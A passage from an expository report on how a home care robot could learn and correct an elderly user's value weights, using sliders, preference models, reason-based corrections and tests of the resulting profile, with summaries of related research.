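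Maria should be free to answer that she doesn't mind, because a forced choice can make a preference look firmer than it is. In the kidney-allocation research behind *Indecision Modeling* (2020), a large majority of participants who had to choose gave the kidney to the patient who had one drink fewer a week. When participants could flip a coin instead, some did, and the paper suggests that people sometimes do this to avoid a difficult decision. The answer "either would have been fine" is useful to the robot because it suggests that Maria gives health and autonomy nearly equal weight, whereas "wait" leaves half of all the combinations of weights open.

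Asking for a reason is the best way to tell the causes of a rejection apart, though the robot has to interpret the reply. *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (2022) proposes a fuller exchange, in which the agent recommends options and explains how they fit the relevant values. The user can then propose another option and argue for it, and the agent checks it against ethical norms and asks questions. If Maria proposed taking the pill at lunch, for example, the robot could ask whether her doctor allows that much delay. The paper presents this exchange as a design, with a longer-term goal that the agent and the user refine the values by learning from each other.

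Showing Maria the weights makes sense once her answers suggest that the weights are the problem. They explain a decision only if the robot used them to make it. If the robot spoke that morning because she had accepted a similar reminder on 3 March, it should show her that precedent instead.

Letting her edit the weights gives her the most control, but also the most opportunity to change things by accident. On an ordinary morning, the robot should stop, ask what she would have preferred, and ask why only if the cause is still unclear. She can adjust the weights with the sliders later, when she has time.

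### Displays of trade-offs outside personal ethics

The idea of letting people inspect a system's model of them dates back to at least 1994. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) cites a conference paper from that year on a "viewable, explained user model". Two later projects show trade-offs to people who design or commission prediction systems, rather than to people who live with a robot.

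*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) comes with a web application that shows how fair a system's decisions are and how useful they are to the decision maker. The paper argues that a system's technical details usually hide its values, and identifies six design decisions that depend on those values. Maria's robot also depends on such decisions, because somebody chose its options and scored them. Showing only the weights would hide those choices. If she could see that a spoken reminder scores 0.5 on autonomy, she could object to that number instead of trying to correct it with a slider.

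*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) reports experts' comments on an interface that shows trade-offs between a system's objectives. They thought it made the trade-offs clear, but one pointed out that it "cannot help with the normative questions". Another imagined a stakeholder saying that a false positive is three times worse than a false negative. Ratios like this might suit Maria better than decimals, so her robot could tell her that health currently counts for nearly twice as much as autonomy. However, the experts only gave opinions about an interface, which don't show that people who edit their weights get decisions they like better.

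### Moving a slider

Suppose Maria has explained that she would rather take the risk than be nagged, and the robot shows her the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. She raises autonomy from 0.3 to 0.4. Because the weights must add up to 1, the other two must fall by a total of 0.1, and what the robot does next depends on how that reduction is divided between them.

| Where the 0.1 comes from | New weights (health, autonomy, privacy) | Wait | Remind |
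|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Privacy | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Both, in proportion | 0.43, 0.40, 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

If the 0.1 comes from health, waiting and reminding tie at 0.62, and any further move from health to autonomy makes the robot wait. In the other two cases it still speaks. A designer who makes the sliders adjust each other automatically therefore partly decides what Maria's edit means. It would be better to ask her which value's weight to reduce.

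The slider can also appear to do nothing. If Maria moves only 0.05 from health to autonomy, the reminder still scores higher, 0.63 to 0.59. She may think she has to move the slider much further, and end up well past the weights she would have chosen. A mark at the point where the decision changes would prevent this.

Raising the weight on privacy would never stop the reminder, because the robot gives waiting and reminding the same privacy score of 0.9. If the other two weights shrink in proportion, Maria could set the privacy weight to 0.9 and still hear the voice the next morning. If her neighbour can hear it through the wall, the reminder's privacy score is wrong, and changing the weight won't correct it.

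### Previewing the other decisions

Maria is thinking about her heart pill, but her weights affect every decision the robot makes by adding up scores. Suppose she settles on 0.35 for health, 0.45 for autonomy and 0.2 for privacy. Before saving the change, the robot could show her how it would affect those other decisions.

| Situation | With the old weights | With the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heart pill one hour late | Remind (0.63 to 0.55) | Wait (0.66 to 0.62) |
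| Heart pill four hours late | Remind (0.63 to 0.48) | Remind (0.62 to 0.60) |
| Maria motionless in her chair for three hours | Ask if she is all right (0.66 to 0.60) | Stay quiet (0.69 to 0.63) |
| Maria collapsed and not responding | Call an ambulance | Call an ambulance |

Waiting scores only 0.05 on health once the pill is four hours late. When Maria has been motionless for three hours, silence scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 on the three values, and asking scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The edit gives her the quiet morning she wanted, but it also stops the robot from checking on her in the chair, which she could hardly have foreseen from the slider. The ambulance still comes because a fixed limit requires the robot to call it.

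The robot can produce most of the preview by recalculating the decisions in its case base. But the case base may not include rare and serious situations, such as Maria sitting motionless for three hours, so the designers should add some. The preview needs to show only the decisions that change, with the most serious first.

A preview can also show that Maria has misidentified what bothers her. If she wants a quiet breakfast but also wants the robot to check on her in the chair, changing the weights is the wrong solution. She needs a narrower instruction, such as no reminders about the heart pill in the first two hours.

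The new weights also conflict with the verdict Maria accepted on 3 March. That verdict implied that health mattered to her at least as much as autonomy, but she has now put autonomy first. The robot should show her the old case and ask whether it still applies. Otherwise it may keep reusing the precedent without consulting the weights, and give her the same reminder the morning after she edited them.

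### Do people know their own weights?

An editor for value weights is useful only if people can tell roughly what their weights are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) compared people's accounts of their moral decisions with the decisions themselves. Over five sessions, participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Those who completed all five then scored eight patient features by how much each had influenced their choices. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words.

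The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and calculated Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. They then measured how much each feature's learned importance differed from the importance the person said it had.

The gap between the scores and the learned importance was largest for the people who answered repeated questions most consistently. Keswani and colleagues think these people relied on very few features but reported that several more had mattered. People who answered less consistently used many features and named many, so their accounts were closer to their choices. The difference between groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

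An invented case shows how the gap can arise. Someone decides almost entirely by how many years of life a patient would gain, so this feature has 80% of the learned importance. When asked to score the features, she gives this one the maximum of 3, but gives four others a 1 each to be polite. Her top feature gets 3 of the 7 points, or 43%, so she has understated its importance by nearly half even though she correctly ranked it first.

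Her ranking would be right even though her scores were not. In the study, the gaps for the rankings and the written strategies did not differ significantly between groups, but the rankings could have been equally inaccurate in every group. Only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, and people that patient may pay more attention than most to how they decide.

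A gap between the weights a person reports and the weights learned from her choices does not prove that her report is wrong. The learned weights depend on the model, and she may have reported what she thinks ought to matter instead of what swayed her. If Maria sets the three weights almost equal although her choices nearly always follow autonomy, she may be misjudging herself, or she may wish she chose differently.

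The robot should therefore treat a slider setting as evidence of the user's values and check it with a concrete choice. It could first ask her which value matters more, then use the preview to find out how much more.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that even choices collected over several sessions don't show why someone's preferences changed, and they call for feedback that includes people's reasons.

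### Correcting the order of reasons

Maria may find it easier to explain what the robot overlooked than to say how much it should count. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a way to learn from such corrections without weights. Their agent uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of default rules, in which each rule links a morally relevant fact to an obligation that another rule can override.

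In their example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. One rule tells it to wait if somebody is on the bridge, because it might push them into the water. Another tells it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, the robot can't do both. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the rules that apply and checks whether any next action would satisfy all of them.
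2. If none would, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks one at random if it has no ranking.
3. If the choice was wrong, a moral judge names the neglected obligation and the reason for it: the robot should have rescued the person because the person was drowning.
4. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

The judge can be a person or a program. The update builds on work by Horty and Ilaria Canavotto, which *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) presented as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing knowledge for machine ethics.

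Suppose Maria's robot follows its rule to remind her when a pill is overdue, and she says, "You should have kept quiet, because I was on the phone." The robot adds a rule to keep quiet during calls and ranks it above the reminder rule. Her reason gave the robot a consideration it lacked, and the correction doesn't change whether the robot checks on her in the chair.

However, the new ranking is absolute, so the robot will now keep quiet during a call even if the pill is four hours late. Maria could correct it again by saying that it should have interrupted because the delay had become dangerous, which would add a more specific, higher-ranked rule. But she would have to notice the problem first, possibly after it had done harm. Fixed limits, such as calling for help when she collapses, must therefore stay outside the ranking.

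### What a correction guarantees

Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version of this agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. According to the thesis, the agent's moral reasoning is guaranteed to agree with an earlier correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts.

The guarantee covers only the facts that the agent records. If Maria's robot records only that she is on the phone, it will treat talking to her sister and waiting on hold with the bank as the same situation.

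It can also fail when three obligations exclude one another. Suppose an overdue pill requires a reminder, a phone call requires waiting, and the daughter's request for news requires a message to her. The robot can take only one of these actions next and has not yet ranked them. It gives the reminder, and Maria says it should have waited. Waiting now ranks above reminding, but it is not yet ranked against messaging the daughter. Under the formal rules, the robot may next time pick at random between waiting and messaging, and Maria will have to correct it again.

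The update can also change more than she intended. The robot ranks the new rule above every rule it was acting on, including those unrelated to the complaint. If it was also following a rule to lock the front door at night, staying quiet during calls will now outrank locking the door.

### Testing the corrections in simulation

Dargasz tested the agent on a simulated bridge, with a judge program that always put rescue before the duty not to push anyone. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both rules and their order. It then delivered the package in all 1,000 test episodes and carried out a rescue in each of the 631 where somebody fell into the water. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, matching the number of episodes in which the two obligations conflicted.

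The agent had learned what it was taught, but the teaching was crude. Dargasz also trained an agent to maximise a weighted sum of rewards for delivering the package, rescuing people and not pushing anyone. That agent carried out a rescue in all 874 test episodes in which somebody fell in, and it pushed nobody because it had learned that there was time to let the bridge clear first.

Dargasz objects that this agent exploited timing peculiar to the simulation, which the judge didn't know about. Another test supports the objection. An agent was trained in the same way with one of two bridges blocked. When the other bridge was blocked instead, the agent reached its destination in only 477 of 1,000 episodes and pushed people 195 times.

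A fixed order has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't respond to changes that should matter. In some tests, every episode began with the conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of knocking the person off the bridge. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the reason-based agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed people 456 times. At 30%, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed people 450 times.

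Dargasz acknowledges that the agent can't take expected outcomes into account, and suggests letting it fulfil a duty "well enough" if the quickest way would violate another duty. Maria's robot could then give the reminder as soon as she hung up.

The simulation also showed that a correction can fail to change the agent's behaviour. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anybody was on it. The agent had learned only to avoid pushing people, so it stepped onto the bridge and the judge objected, although both had the same rules in the same order. Dargasz's agent ignores feedback about an obligation that it already recognises, which keeps its ranking intact but doesn't improve its behaviour. If the robot reminded Maria too softly for her to hear, and she complained that it should have reminded her because the pill was due, it would ignore her and speak just as softly the next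 day. Dargasz suggests that the agent could also learn from the judge's feedback what counts as fulfilling an obligation.

### When corrections contradict each other

The program that served as judge had fixed rules, so it never contradicted itself, but Maria might. On Monday she might say the robot should have kept quiet because she was on the phone, then on Thursday, during another call, say it should have spoken because the pill was overdue.

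Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. Their published algorithm adds rankings but never removes any, so after Thursday each rule would rank above the other, which the logic doesn't allow. If the robot applied the definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other and the robot would recognise neither obligation. Three corrections can cause the same problem less visibly, if Maria ranks quiet above reminders one day, reminders above housework the next, and housework above quiet a week later.

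A home robot should therefore keep the date and circumstances of each correction, and check for a conflict before it changes the order. If it finds one, it can ask Maria what was different. She may only have been on hold on Thursday, in which case the robot can record that fact and keep both corrections. If she can't think of any difference, she should say which order she wants now, and the robot should remove the other one.

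## Updating the value weights from a series of choices

Maria won't always explain a rejection or open the sliders. Often she will just pick another option. One choice reveals little, but the robot sees a few dozen a month. It can adjust her profile after each one, using a formula that links weights to choices.

### From one choice to new weights

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. Developers of language models use it to learn from people's choices between two answers, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. It assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher total, and that they depart from this more often when the totals are close:

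P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × D))

D is A's total minus B's total, and the scale factor s sets how closely the person's choices follow the totals. When one option's total is 0.08 higher, Maria picks that option 52% of the time if s is 1, 69% if s is 10 and 98% if s is 50. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, gives these percentages.

Suppose the robot has weights of 0.5 on health, 0.3 on autonomy and 0.2 on privacy. It reminds Maria about her heart pill, and she replaces "remind" with "wait". For waiting against reminding,

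D = 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.9) = −0.08

With a scale of 10, the model had given her choice a probability of 0.31. The robot now moves the weights in the direction that would have made the choice more probable:

1. It takes the logarithm of P, the probability of what she chose. Logarithms let it add up the evidence from many choices instead of multiplying probabilities.
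2. The slope of ln P with respect to s × D is 1 − P.
3. A small change in one value's weight changes D in proportion to d, the difference between the two options' scores on that value. The slope of ln P with respect to that weight is therefore s × (1 − P) × d.
4. It moves the weight along this slope by a chosen step size:

new weight = old weight + step × s × (1 − P) × d

With a step of 0.05, the weight on health changes by 0.05 × 10 × 0.69 × (−0.4), or about −0.14, and the weight on autonomy rises by the same amount. The weight on privacy doesn't change because the two options score the same on it. The new weights are about 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20. They still add to 1 because the changes cancel here. In other comparisons, the robot has to rescale the weights and stop any of them from falling below zero.

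### How far one choice should move the weights

The designer sets the step size, and it matters a great deal. The table shows what the robot would do after this single choice.

| Step | New weights (health, autonomy, privacy) | Heart pill one hour late | Heart pill four hours late | Maria motionless in her chair for three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 | Remind | Remind | Ask if she is all right |
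| 0.05 | 0.36, 0.44, 0.20 | Wait | Remind | Stay quiet |
| 0.10 | 0.22, 0.58, 0.20 | Wait | Wait | Stay quiet |

With a step of 0.05, the robot does what Maria wanted after one correction, but it also stops checking on her in the chair, which she never mentioned. With a step of 0.01, she has to make the same correction five times before it waits instead of reminding her about the pill, and it still stops checking on her in the chair after the third. The preview of other decisions that she sees when she edits the weights by hand would be just as useful here.

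The step also has to suit the scale. If the designer assumes that Maria follows her weights very closely and sets the scale to 50, the cautious step of 0.01 lowers the weight on health from 0.50 to 0.30 in a single update.

Acceptances move the weights too, because P never quite reaches 1. Suppose the robot treats each accepted reminder as a choice of reminding over waiting, with a step of 0.05. After five ordinary mornings the weights are about 0.69, 0.11 and 0.20, and the robot notifies Maria's daughter instead of speaking, even though Maria has only ever agreed to spoken reminders in the kitchen.

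The robot can avoid this by comparing the reminder with all three options. Maria's first acceptance then mainly raises the weight on privacy, to about 0.26 after rescaling, because notifying her daughter would have greatly reduced her privacy. But this is fair only if Maria knew that the robot might contact her daughter. Counting identical mornings only once is also sensible, as with identical precedents.

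### Keeping several profiles in play

The update so far keeps one set of weights and doesn't record how sure the robot is of them. Bayesian updating records this by giving each possible profile a probability. After every choice, the robot multiplies each profile's probability by how likely the choice was under that profile, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The robot could also use Bayesian updating to choose its questions.

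For example, the robot could have two candidate profiles, one that puts health first (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and one that puts autonomy first (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). It starts out 80% sure of the health-first profile. With a scale of 10, Maria's choice to wait had a probability of 0.31 under the health-first profile and 0.69 under the autonomy-first profile.

| Times Maria has chosen "wait" | Health first | Autonomy first |
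|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |

After one choice, the robot still has good reason to remind her. After two, it is nearly undecided, so it has a reason to ask. If it had started 99% sure, the same first choice would have left it 98% sure. A fixed step of 0.05 would have moved the weights equally far in both cases.

This method is better for a robot whose decisions vary widely in seriousness, because it can act on a probability of 64% when the worst outcome is speaking when Maria doesn't want it to, and require a higher probability before it messages anyone. But the percentages are reliable only if the assumptions behind them are. If the robot counts 30 acceptances on similar mornings as independent evidence, it will become almost certain of a profile that Maria's choices barely support, and will adjust slowly if she changes her mind.

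### Borrowing from other people

In the first week the robot has hardly any of Maria's choices, so it could start from what other users chose. A simple method counts the other users' average as if it were a fixed number of her own choices:

estimate = (n × her own estimate + k × other users' average) / (n + k)

Suppose Maria's first five choices suggest a weight of 0.5 on autonomy, other users average 0.3, and the designer sets k to 10. The robot then uses 0.37. If her choices still suggest 0.5 after she has made 50, the robot uses 0.47, because the other users' average now has little effect.

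Misselhorn's objection to letting the majority decide for a patient applies here, although the majority's influence fades as the patient gives more verdicts. It fades slowest for people who rarely give verdicts, and they may be the frailest.

An average can also fail to match any individual. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) instead sorts people into groups, each with its own way of ranking options by the values at stake. All the groups share one "grounding", an account of how well each option serves each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same structure for agents that take a series of actions. It justifies the groups by arguing that people in one society share a culture, so regularities should appear. The robot could guess Maria's group from her first answers and borrow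 data only from people in that group.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that a learner can't identify groups of users with different preferences from pairwise choices alone, and needs rankings of three or more options. Suppose half the users rank a spoken reminder first, a text second and waiting last, and the other half have the reverse order. If each person answers one anonymous comparison, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random.

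The same problem can occur with one person if the robot misses something that affects her preferences. According to *AllotNet* (2026), earlier work has shown that Bradley–Terry learning then produces a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. Suppose that on 60% of mornings Maria is alone and prefers a voice, then a text to her watch, then waiting. On the other 40% she has a visitor and prefers the text, then waiting, then the voice. With two points for first place and one for second, the text averages 1.4 and the voice 1.2. A robot that can't detect visitors would therefore always send a text, even though she prefers the voice on most mornings. Recording whether anyone else is in the room will correct this, but collecting more of her choices without that information won't.

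### Estimating the weights of reasons

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) gives weights to particular reasons instead of general values. It builds on a common view in philosophy that the balance of reasons for and against an action determines whether it is right or wrong. Other facts can strengthen a reason, weaken it or cancel it.

Suppose an overdue pill gives the robot a reason of weight 3 to remind Maria, and her dislike of interruptions gives it a reason of weight 2 not to. The robot should remind her. If she is on the phone and this adds 1 to the reason against, the two sides balance and either choice is permissible. If her doctor has cancelled the prescription, the reason to remind her drops to zero and the robot should keep quiet. In an ordinary weighted sum, one fact cannot reduce the weight of another to zero.

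Alcaraz and colleagues find the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many training cases it gets right. It then keeps the better sets, mixes parts of them, changes a few weights at random and repeats the process for 100 rounds.

The tests used computer-generated reasons, links between them and correct answers, rather than people's moral judgements. With 200 training cases and 50 considerations, the estimated weights gave the right answer in about 90% or more of 300 new cases. With equal weights, accuracy was still between 62% and 73%, so estimating the weights added 22 to 28 percentage points. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing which facts count for or against which actions, knowledge that experts would have to supply in practice.

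Accuracy also stayed above 90% when the researchers replaced up to 40% of the training answers with random ones. This is an advantage over GenEth, which can't learn from contradictory cases until someone removes the contradictions. But random errors partly cancel out. If Maria says "fine" whenever she is tired, her errors all favour acceptance, and the algorithm would learn them as if they were her view.

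### METHAD's map of influences

Human judgements did go into METHAD, a program that advises on treatment decisions in hospitals. In *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues describe the program as a map of weighted connections. Facts about the case, such as whether the patient can make her own decisions, feed into points on the map that stand for doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Each point adds up its weighted inputs, converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on. After several rounds the numbers settle, and the program recommends the treatment if the last one is 0.5 or more.

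In one example, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's support for treating rises sharply at first because the benefit is so large, then falls once the effect of the patient's capacity to decide has spread through the map. It finally advises against treatment, as MedEthEx would.

A genetic algorithm set the strength of the connections from 69 published cases, using textbook solutions and the judgements of the project's ethicists. METHAD's advice matched the ethicists' judgements in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the cases held back for testing. The gap suggests that the map partly memorised its training cases. Meier and colleagues think the advice would need hundreds more cases to be robust.

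Maria would take many months to give hundreds of verdicts, so a personal robot would have too few to adjust so many connections. It could start from a map that ethicists had trained and adjust only the few connections that lead from health, autonomy and privacy to the final decision. Nobody has tried this with METHAD, which was trained on ethicists' recommendations for patients in general.

### Learning scores and weights from behaviour

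So far, someone has set each of Maria's scores by judgement, such as 0.5 on autonomy for a spoken reminder. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn the scores as well as the weights. Their program first takes pairs of action sequences, each pair labelled with how much better one sequence serves a given value, and fits scores to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then looks for weights that would reproduce an agent's observed behaviour.

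The weights depend on the units of the scores. In one example, a short city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, with a total of −5.4 against −5.6. Recording travel time in units a tenth the size would change the efficiency scores to −18 and −21, and a driver with the same weights would then take the city route.

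The tests used simulated agents whose weights the researchers had set. In a firefighting simulation with two values, the program recovered the weights almost exactly, for example 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent with 0.2 and 0.8. It was less exact on a map based on Shanghai's roads, where it estimated weights of 0.15 on sustainability, 0.41 on comfort and 0.45 on efficiency for an agent whose actual weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. It still predicted 95% of that agent's preferences between routes, because fast roads also save fuel and many combinations of weights lead to the same choices.

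Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that the weights are right. If every option that invades Maria's privacy also limits her autonomy, the robot can predict her choices accurately even with the two weights swapped, until someone adds an option that affects one value but not the other.

The test conditions also favoured the method. The agents did add up weighted scores, as the method assumes, and the program had access to their full decision rules instead of a limited record of what they did. Learning the scores took 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had earlier tried a similar framework for single decisions on real data, but experiments with real series of actions have not yet been done.

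### Where weighted sums fail

People often don't decide by adding up weighted scores. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes how 20 people in the United States explained which of two patients should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. One participant considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether there are two children or one. A single weight on the number of dependants can't express this, since it makes the second dependant matter as much as the first.

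Some features mattered only in combination. For instance, two participants cared about a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. In a weighted sum, a feature's importance doesn't depend on the other features.

Another participant looked at years of life first and turned to dependants only if the years were close. A rule like this can produce circular preferences. Suppose Maria compares a soft chime, a spoken reminder and a repeating alarm. They score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on health, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on autonomy. She goes by health unless the difference is less than 0.15, in which case she goes by autonomy. She then prefers the chime to the spoken reminder, the spoken reminder to the alarm, and the alarm to the chime. No weights can reproduce these preferences, because the option with the highest total would beat both others.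 The update would push the weights back and forth for as long as she kept answering.

Most participants liked the idea of giving features priority weights, and many thought it described what they did. When the interviewers asked for the weights, the participants could say only which features counted for more.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for such rules. It first learns how each person transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it or treating it as yes or no, and then combines the results with the logistic formula. A plain logistic model is the special case in which every feature counts in proportion to its size. They fitted both models to kidney decisions by 15 people in one study and 40 in another, using 70% of each person's answers to predict the rest.

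| Decisions by | Plain logistic model | Model with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 15 participants | 90% | 90% |
| 40 participants | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated people who followed explicit rules | 85% | 89% |

The weighted sum predicted real people's choices almost as well as the new model, but the new model also showed how they decided. One participant treated any number of dependants above zero as roughly the same, and cared about the years a patient would gain only if the patient had no dependants. The logistic model captured neither rule, though it predicted 76% of that person's choices, compared with 78% for the new model.

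For Maria's everyday reminders, the weighted sum is probably good enough. It becomes risky when the robot faces a situation unlike those it learned from or has to explain its decisions. For example, if Maria tolerates two interruptions a day but hates a third, a fixed penalty per interruption may fit her choices well in quiet weeks but fail badly on the first busy day.

The designer can fix some of this while keeping the weights. For example, the third interruption of the day can have a lower autonomy score than the first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using different weights in different contexts, such as for a driver who puts speed first on the open road and sustainability first in crowded districts. Maria could have one set of weights for when she is alone and another for when she has company. But each set would be learned from only some of her verdicts, so learning would be slower.

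### Values that Maria will not trade

Suppose Maria refuses to have a camera in her bathroom, whatever the benefit to her health. A large weight on privacy can't guarantee that her refusal is respected. Even with weights of 0.9 on privacy and 0.1 on health, an option that loses 0.1 on privacy and gains a full point on health scores higher overall, because the weighted gain (0.10) exceeds the weighted loss (0.09). *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues more broadly that adding up values settles every trade-off automatically and so hides conflict between a person's own priorities. It keeps the priorities separate and allows them to conflict.

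A stricter alternative is a lexicographic order, in which the robot compares options on the most important value and considers the next value only if the options tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes this for moral requirements on AI systems, but notes that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to fetch coffee by car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. If privacy came first in Maria's home, the robot might likewise refuse to reorder her pills because the pharmacy would learn her address.

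A threshold like those in Chaput's system avoids both problems if the robot rules out every option that falls below it. The robot has to ask her for such a rule rather than infer it from her choices, because a long run of refusals could mean either that she would never agree or that nobody has yet offered her enough in return. She can also withdraw the rule later, which she couldn't do with a fixed limit.

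### When the new weights contradict an old precedent

The robot still holds the precedent of 3 March, when Maria accepted a reminder about her heart pill. It has since learned weights of 0.36, 0.44 and 0.20, which give waiting a score of 0.65 and reminding a score of 0.62. Now that she has missed the pill again, the robot would remind her if it followed the precedent but wait if it used the weights.

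If the weights changed because she replaced "remind" with "wait" on a morning just like the one in March, the robot doesn't need the weights to settle the matter. It has two different verdicts on the same situation, which make the case base inconsistent under the reason model. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) gives a test for this inconsistency that the robot could run whenever it stores a verdict.

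Courts resolve such conflicts partly by the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) works out when these two principles give a clear answer, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also models both. Maria's verdicts can be ranked by how carefully she considered them. One she gave after looking through the robot's decisions one evening deserves more authority than "stop" shouted from the shower. If her newer verdict is at least as considered as the old one, it should win. If she gave the newer one in more of a hurry, date and rank conflict, and the robot should ask her.

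The conflict is harder to settle if she has said nothing more about the heart pill. She may have reached the same weights by rejecting other interruptions, such as questions about lunch and warnings about an open window. With a scale of 10, a lead of 0.03 for waiting means a 58% chance that she would prefer waiting, which leaves a 42% chance that she wants the reminder.

We can compare the possible responses by assuming that an unwanted reminder causes Maria 1 unit of trouble, missing a reminder she wanted causes 3, and a question the evening before causes 0.3.

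| Response | If she still wants the reminder | If she now prefers quiet | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the precedent and remind her | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Follow the weights and wait | 3 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Ask her the evening before | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Asking is the best option when the chance that she wants the reminder is between 10% and 70%, as it is here. The robot should follow the precedent above that range and the weights below it. If it can't ask, it should remind her even though she probably prefers quiet, because missing a reminder she wanted would be worse for her than getting one she didn't. The range depends on invented values for how bad each outcome is, and it would be narrower for someone who hates questions.

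The 42% figure also leaves out the precedent, which is direct evidence about this pill, whereas the weights come from choices about lunch and windows. If the robot had also used the March verdict to set the weights, agreement between the weights and the precedent would not count as two independent confirmations.

When the robot does ask, it should find out how far the change extends. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) represents overruling as reversing an earlier ranking of values. Its example is an American case in which one man chased a fox and another caught it. The court put legal certainty first and let the second man keep the fox. The losing side's argument reverses that ranking only for hunting, where rewarding the chase helps rid farms of foxes. Maria may likewise put quiet ahead of health for this pill, for all her pills or for everything the robot does.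 The robot has reason to leave the new weights as they are only in the last case.

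## Testing the profile and telling a change of mind from noise

Weights that fit Maria's past choices may still predict her next ones badly. The robot can test the weights by predicting verdicts it hasn't learned from, asking her about the same case twice, and counting how often she overrides it.

### Predicting verdicts the robot has not seen

Suppose the robot has 100 of Maria's verdicts. It sets aside the latest 20, learns her weights from the other 80 and predicts the 20. If it picked the 20 at random instead, it could use Friday's verdict to predict Thursday's, which it can never do in real use.

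A profile can score well without capturing anything specific to Maria. If she accepts 85% of the robot's decisions, a program that always predicts "accept" will be right about 85% of the time. The profile has to beat that, which means correctly predicting some of her rejections. The test should also exclude near-copies of the training cases. If 60 of the 100 verdicts concern the same heart pill at breakfast, a test drawn from them will mostly measure whether the robot has memorised her verdict on that one case.

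Even a fair test on 20 verdicts gives only a rough estimate of a profile's accuracy. If the profile gets 17 right, its real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. A test this small can expose a terrible profile but can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

Overrides are easier to collect because Maria makes them anyway. Suppose she overrides 6 decisions out of 60 in March and 3 out of 60 in April. The profile may have improved, or the robot may have stopped making the kind of decision she used to override. The robot should therefore count overrides separately for reminders, questions and messages. It should also leave out decisions Maria didn't know about, such as a text to her daughter, because she couldn't have overridden them.

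### Easy to use but poor at predicting

*Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* (Seakgwa, 2024) reports a test of this kind, run at the University of Cape Town. Most people can't say whether they are utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for everyone, or deontologists, who think some duties bind us whatever the consequences. Seakgwa built three web tools that infer a user's moral theory from answers to easier questions. The tools could also label someone an egoist or a believer in divine command. They were meant for Genet (no relation to GenEth), a model of a machine whose user chooses the moral theory it follows.

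With one tool, participants rated how far they agreed with 34 statements from psychologists' questionnaires. With another, they judged 31 short scenes about values such as care, fairness and loyalty. With the last, they read thought experiments and chose which of four principles they would apply to each. They then judged new dilemmas and rated a plain statement of each theory, so Seakgwa could check whether the labels predicted their answers.

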